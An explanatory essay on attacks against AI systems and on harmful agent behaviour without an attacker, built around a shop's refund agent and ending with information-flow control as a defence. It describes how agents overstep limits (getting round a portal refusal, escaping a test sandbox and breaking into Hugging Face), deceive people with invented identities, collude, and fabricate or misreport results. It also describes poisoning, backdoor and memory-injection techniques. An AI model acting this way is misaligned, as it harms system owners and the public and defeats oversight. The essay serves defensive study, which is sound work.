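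Near any particular input, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. An attacker with white-box access can therefore calculate which small change would move the output fastest toward the result he wants, make it, and repeat the calculation from there. A black-box attacker can estimate that change by submitting variations of the input and comparing the results. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 attempts. He can also train a substitute model, work out an attack on it, and try that attack on the real one. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Researchers used a substitute to get past Proofpoint's email protection system.

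The shop's login and permissions don't prevent any of this, since every customer may submit claims about their own orders. Limiting claims per account, a conventional control, slows trial and error. At one claim a day, 1,000 attempts would take almost three years. An attacker would be faster with many accounts, and might need only one attempt with a good substitute.

A study by Apruzzese and others, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much criminals use these methods. It examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages about which the detector was uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. However, the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently accepted, which would include those from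 a well-optimised attack.

Attacks on identity checks follow a similar pattern. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, made deepfakes, or held up pictures of someone else. Many of these attempts presumably failed. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get the service to verify fake driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Most of these attackers seem to have relied on simple tricks, so a defence that stops only mathematically optimal changes would miss much of what they do.

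Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. The most established is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Many other defences worked only against the attacks their inventors had tried. One group of researchers broke 13 of them by designing an attack for each.

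### False statements in the proper form

An attacker can also give the system false information that contains no instructions or mathematical tricks. The system then makes a decision that would be correct if the information were true.

Outsiders can also supply false facts through documents. Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. Suppose the refund agent can search the web for product recalls. Someone posts a convincing but false notice on a forum, saying that a manufacturer has recalled a model of headphones and that retailers must refund buyers in full. The agent finds the notice and issues refunds.

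A planted document changes the decision only if the search selects it and the model relies on it over any document that contradicts it. An attacker can make selection more likely by using the words a genuine question would contain. Whether the model then relies on the document depends on how much else the system finds. Many other documents will cover a well-known product, but a false claim about an obscure one may be the only result.

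Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge base poisoning and list it as a form of indirect prompt injection. They cite an attack called Phantom, in which a single planted document was enough to influence a system's answers. That classification fits some cases, but the recall notice contains no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. Perfectly separating commands from data would not help either, because the model would be correctly treating the notice as data.

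Access control helps when the documents belong to the shop. If only three employees can edit the refund policy, a customer can't add a generous clause to it. But access control doesn't protect the system when it relies on sources that outsiders can write, and shops often add a search tool so the system can read those sources.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

An injected instruction normally stops working when the conversation ends. But if it gets into the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, it can affect decisions for months.

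Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using this to promote themselves. A company's website has a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the visitor's own assistant, with a request already filled in. The request includes the page summary the visitor expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free software that website owners can add just by installing a plug-in. Its makers market it as search-engine optimisation for language models.

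These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its example of a finance director who signs a large contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is invented. The number of people whose assistants gave worse advice is unknown. The researchers looked only at links in emails, so they would have missed buttons that nobody had sent by email, and more than 31 companies are probably trying this.

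Copilot could in principle have treated the attacker's text in EchoLeak as untrusted because it came from outside. Here the text arrives as the user's own request. He is logged in and clicked the link himself. Authentication works correctly, and a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content would misclassify this text as his instructions. An assistant could instead display the request and wait for the user to send it, though many people would probably send it without reading to the end.

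A planted memory can also benefit people who did not plant it. Microsoft warns that once an assistant has recorded a website as authoritative, it may trust the comments strangers post there too.

If the shop's refund agent keeps separate notes for each customer, a false note affects only the claims of the customer who planted it. If the agent also keeps general notes, for example on which couriers often lose parcels, one customer's false note could affect any of its 10,000 decisions a day. Keeping each customer's notes separate is ordinary access control, and here it would prevent most of the damage.

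### Poisoned training data

Some of the oldest attacks on machine learning target the training data. In 2008, researchers showed how to poison a spam filter by sending it spam full of words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to treat these words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate emails. An attack like this lowers the filter's accuracy for everyone, so the filter's owner is likely to notice.

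An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour he wants. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. The attacker needs to influence some of the training data and, later, an input in which to put the trigger.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the training database to poison an AI agent's training data. Suppose a shop retrains its agent every month on past claims and staff decisions. A group of customers with genuine claims put the same odd phrase in their messages. Staff correctly approve the claims, and the agent may learn to associate the phrase with refunds. The group then uses it in false claims. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, because every training example has the right answer. It generally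 takes more examples than an attack in which the attacker also chooses the answers.

The number of examples an attacker needs matters a great deal for large language models, which learn from a sizeable part of the public web. In earlier studies, researchers assumed the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used in such an attack.

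Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mainly a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers could measure it without further training.

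Souly and colleagues compared how unpredictable a model's text was with and without the trigger, using a measure called perplexity. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

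They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a refund agent. Developers train a model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage would survive a realistic version of this later training. In one of their smaller experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not test complicated behaviour, such as an agent that takes a harmful action only in certain situations. The largest models they tested had 13 billion parameters, and many models in use are far larger.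 They inserted the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them where a developer collects text and get them past any filtering. Earlier work they cite argues that this is practical, and that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia.

The study does not show that a stranger could teach the shop's agent to pay whenever it reads a certain word. But it removes one reason for doubt, which was that his few documents would get lost among billions of others. Conventional controls offer little protection at this stage because anyone can publish a web page and the developer's software is allowed to read it. Restricting who can edit the dataset helps only after the developer has collected it.

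### Backdoors hidden by the trainer

Few organisations train their own models, and those that buy one have to trust the seller. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest seller could hide a backdoor that the buyer has no practical way to find. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn how to change a few insignificant digits in the loan amount so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank can test the classifier on thousands of real applications without coming across one altered in this way.

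Their first result applies to a buyer who can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. It holds for any training method, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

The construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects files from tampering. The seller adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component produces whatever output the seller wants. Otherwise the original classifier decides. Only someone with the seller's secret key can make a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even after seeing other people's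 altered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that such a backdoor can survive if the buyer trains the model further. They do not try to hide the added component from a buyer who can examine the model's internals.

The second result covers a buyer with full access to the model and its training data, but it applies to much simpler models. These are neural networks with one hidden layer, in which the training method sets the first group of weights at random. The seller uses the correct method on the correct data and cheats only in how he generates the random numbers. He hides a pattern in them so that adding a secret key to any input flips the classifier's output. Finding the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction for another type of simple network relies on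 a different hard problem, planted clique.

The second result does not extend to large language models, which have many layers and whose developers adjust the weights over long training. The paper left open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. The first result is more general, but a buyer who can inspect the model may be able to detect the backdoor. The shop usually can't inspect its model, because it uses the model over the internet and never sees the weights.

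Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The buyer adds random noise to several copies of each input, runs the model on them and averages the outputs, so that small secret changes to the input have little effect. The buyer has to know roughly how small those changes are, and a seller who expects the noise can design a backdoor that uses larger ones.

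It might seem that a stranger who poisons training data could hide a trigger equally well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint, argues that he can't if his only means of installing it is the labels on poisoned examples. Let V be the attacker's secret rule, so that V(x) = 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. He labels a set of examples S according to V, and someone trains a model on them. Let B be a test of whether a model shows the planted behaviour on a given input. Then

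h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that says yes on roughly the same inputs as V. In other words, the training process has learned the secret rule from the examples in S. A defender who has as many labelled examples, and who knows the training method, could run the same process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, then the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

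Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together, but neither attacker nor defender did better than chance when the rule depended on a cryptographically hard problem. This is compatible with the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their dishonest seller tampers with the weights or the random numbers, which someone who only poisons data can't access.

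The argument is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs full access to the model and many inputs that are known triggers. An organization that doesn't suspect anything has no such inputs, so the result is more useful to investigators after an attack than to a buyer who wants to know whether a model is safe.

### Why a signature does not make a file true

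A natural response to all these attacks is to sign everything, so that the system accepts only data and models from known sources. The check can be written as

verify(public key, file, signature) = yes or no

A valid signature means that whoever holds the matching secret key signed exactly this file. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file, likewise shows only whether the file has changed.

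Suppose the courier signs its delivery records. A driver leaves a parcel at number 14 instead of number 41 and marks it as delivered. The false record has a valid signature, and correcting the record without the courier's key would make the signature invalid.

The same problem affects training data. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers clean a dataset and then protect it against later changes. This is good advice, but a checksum also protects any poisoned documents that the cleaning missed. There might be only 250 of them in a dataset as large as the biggest one in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length.

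A signature on a model file proves that the buyer received what the seller released. It protects against a criminal who swaps the file on the way, but not against the seller Goldwasser and colleagues describe, who signs a backdoored model with his own genuine key. The buyer could also demand a mathematical proof that the seller ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. Even that would not rule out their second kind of backdoor, for which the seller uses the agreed method and data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. The buyer would have to supply those numbers himself or get proof that they were generated honestly.

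Signatures are still worth having because they narrow down who could be responsible for a false tracking record. Without them, anyone who can alter a record on its way to the shop can get a refund. If the courier signs its records, a fraudster would need to steal its key or bribe or deceive a driver, and the shop would know which company to ask about the missing parcel.

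## Harmful decisions with no attacker

Poisoned data, planted instructions and false claims all come from people who want a particular result. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems, opened unpublished government files and tried to deceive strangers without being asked. Their operators had given them tests to pass or questions to answer.

These decisions lacked integrity mainly because the principal would not have endorsed them with accurate information. Companies and governments disagree about whether such cases are security problems, safety problems or plain errors. The label influences who investigates and whom the company tells.

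### Security, safety and error

An error is a wrong result from a system that was doing the task its principal gave it, by means the principal would accept. A safety failure, in the narrow sense used here, is a decision to pursue a goal or use a method that the principal would reject. AI companies call this misalignment. OpenAI defines it as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Engineers often use "safety" more broadly, to include a car that misreads a road sign, which is an error under the definitions here. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability that the owner of the information or system did not agree to.

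Errors and safety failures differ in how the decision went wrong, while a security failure is defined by its effect. The same decision can therefore be both a safety failure and a security failure.

| What the refund agent does | How the decision went wrong | Is it also a security failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a claim after misreading the refund policy | Error | No |
| Sends a customer's address to the wrong person after misreading an order | Error | Yes |
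| Pays every claim, because happy customers raise its score | Safety failure | No |
| Opens a staff file it has no permission to read, to settle a claim | Safety failure | Yes |

The victim of an AI system's harmful action may not be able to tell an attack from an accident, even though some engineers would count only the attack as a security failure. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though his company still had the same damage to repair.

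### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One agent looked for answers on four Australian government websites. Officials said that on three of them it used only public information it was authorised to see. The fourth was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal refused the agent's request, but the agent got round the refusal and opened files that were not public.

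The portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records, and officials do not believe the agent saw anyone's medical information. The harm so far is that the government lost control of some unpublished files and had to set up a task force to investigate. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI did not notify Australia until 10 September.

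The incident was both a safety failure and a security failure. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and the Australian government called it unauthorised access. The portal's access rule correctly refused the request, but the software did not enforce the refusal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI authorised the agents to attack the software in the test and to install the packages they needed. It meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. It had left out safeguards that are in the versions customers use, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

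The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote the paper.

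According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, saw credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

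The agents' motive was to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags anyway, but they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scoring program would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent got its flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

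Many agents wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation. This decision also fails the second part of decision integrity, because an agent with no authority determined it. The mechanism is much like prompt injection, except that no human attacker wrote the text. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

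METR's counts are approximate. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what led to its decision, but the messages and actions of the agents under study point to the same motive.

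OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as both a security incident and a case of misalignment. From mid-May, its agents also reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI classified the edits as misalignment only, and did not disclose them until outside researchers had published their findings. According to its statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it followed its security procedure for Hugging Face because misalignment there had affected the security of OpenAI and others. But the wiki's owners presumably hadn't agreed to thousands of edits by OpenAI's agents either, even if their software allowed them. If so, the edits were a security failure too, though a smaller one.

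### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could help criminals. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

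In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

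In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used the accounts of several people it had invented to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

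AISI declared a security incident but stressed that no agent had escaped from its test environment. The agents had permission to use the internet, where anyone can open an account or write to a stranger. AISI objected to what the agents did with that access.

The case was probably a safety failure, but AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it mistook the volunteer for a simulated character, it made a factual error, and its operator might have accepted the same lies inside the test. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

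### Everyday tasks

All three cases happened in training or testing, and in two of them the operator had asked the agents to hack something, which most businesses don't do. But some of the six misalignment reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 involved ordinary office work.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a case in which someone asked a model for a company's earnings figures. The model looked for access keys that other people had left exposed and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. Someone who saw only the final answer would have called it an error, because language models often get facts wrong. They would have had to see the steps in between to recognise a safety failure and the unauthorised use of someone else's keys. In another case, a user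 asked a model for a source for its answer about the size of lakes. The model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it, and did not tell the user. OpenAI says that these reports do not show how often such incidents happen.

An agent can also do damage using only its own credentials. Suppose the shop has 1,200 open refund claims, all valid, worth an average of £40. A manager tells the refund agent to clear them by Friday and spend no more than £20,000. Paying them all would cost £48,000, so the task is impossible, but the manager hasn't calculated the total. The agent has permission to delete duplicate claims from the live database. It pays 500 claims, labels the other 700 as duplicates, deletes them and reports that it has finished.

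For each deletion, the access rule gives

allow(refund agent, delete duplicate, claim) = yes

because the rule relies on the agent to decide which claims are duplicates. The manager sees an empty queue and a bill of exactly £20,000. The shop has lost the records of 700 customers to whom it owes £28,000. This is a safety failure, and also a security failure, because the shop never agreed to destroy valid records. Had the agent honestly mistaken the claims for duplicates, it would have been an error with the same effect.

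Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent with a goal and some access sometimes deletes data or changes a setting when nobody wanted it to, and that in some cases it then reports that everything went fine.

### How far an agent resembles a dishonest employee

Security teams already deal with insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, will use it to harm the organisation, deliberately or through carelessness. A clerk who copies the customer list before joining a competitor has a genuine login and permission to read the list. The refund agent that deletes 700 claims also has a genuine login and permission to delete them.

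Much of the usual advice therefore still applies, including least privilege, withdrawing access when a task ends, and having a person approve anything irreversible. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that relying on alignment alone is like planning "to only hire nice people" as a defence against insiders. Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent should have less access than the employee it works for, because it may reach a goal in ways the employee would not.

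The comparison to an employee fits the shop's deletions better than the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, in which agents got into systems they had no right to enter. Those cases are more like an employee breaking into another company, which is burglary even if he does it during working hours.

Investigators also look for employees with a motive, such as debt or a grudge, but the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a good score. A company can test a model before using it, but the result depends heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

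Deterrence also works much less well on agents than on employees. An employee may hold back for fear of losing his job or going to prison, but an agent's run ends no matter what it does. Some of the agents METR studied volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help other agents. They did try to avoid low scores, and at least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in falsifying their records to fool the scoring program. Penalties can teach an agent, like a person, to hide what it does. The threat of legal liability may still influence the company that runs the agent, which can decide how much access to give it.

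Agents also work fast. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Scott points out that employees usually accumulate excessive access gradually, as they change jobs, while an agent can create another agent mid-task and raise access questions that nobody had considered.

The most important difference for the shop is that many agents can be copies of one model. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. It would be very hard to get 90% of a company's staff to join in a crime that quickly. This weakens Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. Suppose a harmful action needs the approval of ten agents, and each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decided independently, the action would still go through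 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The agents in the attack influenced one another, so the true figure could be higher. A few agents refused, which shows that copies do not always decide alike, but the attack went ahead because it did not need every agent's agreement.

### Whether tighter permissions would be enough

Supporters of least privilege would say that all these cases are access failures and should be fixed by tightening permissions. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that alignment consists of "rules and guidelines" rather than hard stops, and is unlikely ever to suit risky systems. A commentary in Global Security Mag on an incident OpenAI had first classified as misalignment argues that alignment tests show how a model is supposed to behave, but not what it can technically access.

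The cases give this view considerable support. If the Medicare portal had enforced its refusal, the agent could not have opened the files. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of evaluation. If the agents could have reached only the sites with the tools they needed, they could hardly have written to the volunteer.

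The opposing view is that nobody can list every harmful route to a goal in advance. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which recalls folk tales where wishes come true in ways the wisher never wanted. An agent that takes 20 steps, choosing from 10 permitted actions at each step, can follow 10²⁰ different sequences, and an access rule usually checks each action separately.

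Supporters of access control reasonably answer that a permission system doesn't need to list the harmful routes, because it can list the few permitted actions and refuse everything else. This works well when the task is narrow. The refund agent only needs to read an order, pay or refuse a refund, and pass a claim to staff, so it doesn't need the open internet. An agent that does research or writes software is harder to restrict this way, because a list long enough for the job will include actions that can also do harm. OpenAI's list was already fairly short. According to METR, the agents at Hugging Face could leave messages for one another with only the permissions they needed to install software.

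Even a short list of permissions has to be enforced. OpenAI had correctly denied these agents access to the internet, but they found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to block it, and the enforcement failed. More layers of enforcement would help, and so would agents less inclined to look for a way through. But making agents a hundred times less inclined to do so may not be enough by itself. If that had cut the number of attacking agents from 700 to seven, those seven might still have got in, since a single agent could find a way and share it with the rest.

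The shop's manager could take away the refund agent's permission to delete claims. This would protect the 700 records, a real gain with almost no downside. But the agent could still empty the queue by refusing 700 valid claims, and the shop can't take away the agent's permission to refuse claims, because turning down false ones is part of its job. Staff could limit the damage by reviewing refusals, or by letting the agent report that the budget is too small. OpenAI says it is now training its models to point out impossible tasks or stop safely. That should help, though probably not in every case, because some of AISI's agents targeted real people even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

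## Knowing where the data behind a decision came from

Tighter permissions limit what the refund agent can do, but access rules don't take into account where a value came from. If the agent tries to pay £80 into a bank account, the same rule applies whether the account number came from the shop's own records or from a stranger's message. Data-flow maps, provenance and information-flow control each deal with the origin of data in a different way.

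A data-flow map shows which parts of a system feed which others, but not what happened in a particular case, such as order 5521. Someone could draw the shop's map in an afternoon. It would have arrows into the refund agent from the customer's message, the order database, the refund policy, the courier's tracking page and the agent's memory, and arrows out to the payment tool, the customer and the memory. Drawing it would reveal that outsiders can influence three of the five inputs: the message, the tracking page (through a free-text field) and the memory (which can store customers' words).

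Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For the account number on order 5521, it might show that the customer entered the number at checkout on 4 May, that the shop received a payment from that account the same day, and that the agent later copied the number from the order record.

Information-flow control uses a record of where data came from to decide whether they may affect an action. Software labels data by origin or sensitivity at each source, the point where data enter the system. It checks the labels at each sink, the point where data affect a consequential action such as a payment, and blocks the action if the labels don't allow it.

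### Decision provenance

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed keeping a history of decisions as well as of data. It would cover the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, including choices made when designing the system. The history of a refund would include the developers' choice of a £200 limit. It would also include effects after the payment, such as an increase in a fraud score that goes up with each refund and affects the customer's next claim.

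Most technical work on accountability at the time examined how the algorithm worked. Singh and his colleagues argued that the law usually requires less detailed information, such as which organisations took part and what each did with the data. If the shop knows what data the courier, the model's supplier and the payment company each passed on, it can often work out who owes the customer an explanation without anyone examining the model.

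Organisations usually lose track of data when it passes between two pieces of software or two companies. The shop knows that a delivery record came from the courier, but it may not know that the courier used a subcontractor, or that the subcontractor's driver marks all his parcels as delivered at the end of the day. Singh and colleagues set out a research programme and didn't test a working system. Recording where data came from also doesn't block a bad decision by itself, so the shop could have a complete record and still pay a thief.

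### Labels for secrecy and trust

The mathematics of information-flow control dates from the 1970s, and Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, restate it for AI agents. Every piece of data x carries a label with two parts:

λ(x) = (C(x), I(x))

C stands for confidentiality, or how secret the data are. I stands for integrity, which here means only how far the organisation trusts the source. In the simplest scheme, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), data are either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted.

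Larger organisations need more levels, and can't always rank one above another. Dorothy Denning's 1976 scheme therefore arranges them in a lattice, an ordering in which any two levels have a single lowest level at or above both and a single highest level at or below both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read a document. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

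When software combines x and y, the result takes the higher secrecy and the lower integrity:

C(result) = C(x) ⊔ C(y)

I(result) = I(x) ⊓ I(y)

The symbol ⊔ picks the lowest level at or above both inputs, and ⊓ picks the highest level at or below both. A summary of a secret file and a stranger's email is therefore secret and untrusted. At a sink, the software allows the data through only if

C(data) ≤ C(sink) and I(data) ≥ I(sink)

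where C(sink) is the highest secrecy the sink may receive and I(sink) is the lowest integrity it accepts. The condition on secrecy comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who published it in 1973. Kenneth Biba's 1977 condition on integrity runs the other way, and stops untrusted data from reaching places that need trusted data.

A request to an outside server should not contain data labeled secret or untrusted. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the web address that carried the data out would have been labeled both, because it combined an employee's private files with instructions from a stranger's email.

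Data can also influence an action without becoming part of it. In the rule "if the message contains the word 'urgent', pay £50", the amount doesn't come from the message, but the customer still decides whether the payment happens. The software therefore also keeps a label for the point the program has reached. Every step inside an "if" takes on the label of the condition as well as the labels of the data it uses.

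### Noninterference

The guarantee that all this bookkeeping aims at is called noninterference. For integrity, it means that changing the untrusted inputs makes no difference to the trusted outputs. Let x ≈ y mean that x and y agree in all their trusted parts. A program P then has noninterference if, for all inputs x and y,

x ≈ y implies P(x) ≈ P(y)

The secrecy version replaces "trusted" with "public". If two inputs differ only in their secrets, their public outputs are the same, so nobody can learn the secrets from those outputs.

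A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even on identical inputs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, therefore compare the probabilities of trusted outputs for two inputs that differ only in their untrusted data. If the program always finishes, the probabilities must be equal. If it might not, they may differ by no more than the average chance that a run fails to finish. If that chance is 4% for both inputs, the untrusted data can shift the probability of any trusted output by at most 4 percentage points.

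Noninterference is hard to check from outside because it compares two runs, and a log shows only one. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reviewing an agent's add-ons before installing them. Two email add-ons can have identical code and differ only in their written instructions, with one add-on's instructions telling the model to copy a password into the message. If the review method can't tell these instructions apart, the reviewer has to keep checking both add-ons while they run.

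### The refund agent, step by step

Suppose a customer's card has expired, so that the shop has to refund his £80 headphones to a bank account. The payment tool needs an order number, an amount and an account number. The shop labels its data like this:

| Data | Source | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Login session | Secret | Trusted |
| Price and account number | Order record | Secret | Trusted |
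| Refund policy | Staff document | Public | Trusted |
| Delivery status | Courier's signed record | Secret | Trusted |
| Delivery notes | Free text on the tracking page | Secret | Untrusted |
| "It never came" | Customer's message | Secret | Untrusted |

The account number in the order record also came from the customer originally. The shop trusts the number because, before applying the label, it independently checked that a payment had arrived from that account.

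The customer writes that his headphones never came and asks for the money in account 20481937.

1. The agent proposes to pay £80 for order 5521 into account 20481937. It copied this number from the message, so the number is untrusted. The payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, and the software blocks the call.
2. The agent proposes the same payment, but with the account number from the order record. The order number, the amount and the account number are now all trusted, and this part of the check passes.
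3. The software checks why the payment is happening. The agent will pay only if it accepts that the parcel never came, and that claim is untrusted. Under the strict rule, everything that depends on the claim is untrusted too, including the payment, so the software blocks it.

The block in step 1 depends on where the number came from, not on whether the message fooled the model or what the digits are. Even if the customer had typed the same number that is in the order record, the agent would still have to take it from the record.

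The same rule would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, but so would the simpler check against the email address on file. Labels are more useful when a value can arrive by a route nobody thought to check, such as when the agent copies an account number into its memory on Monday and uses it on Tuesday.

At step 3, the strict rule would block every refund for a missing parcel, even when the claim is honest. The shop doesn't want noninterference here. A customer's report that his parcel is missing should affect whether he gets a refund, but never which account receives the money.

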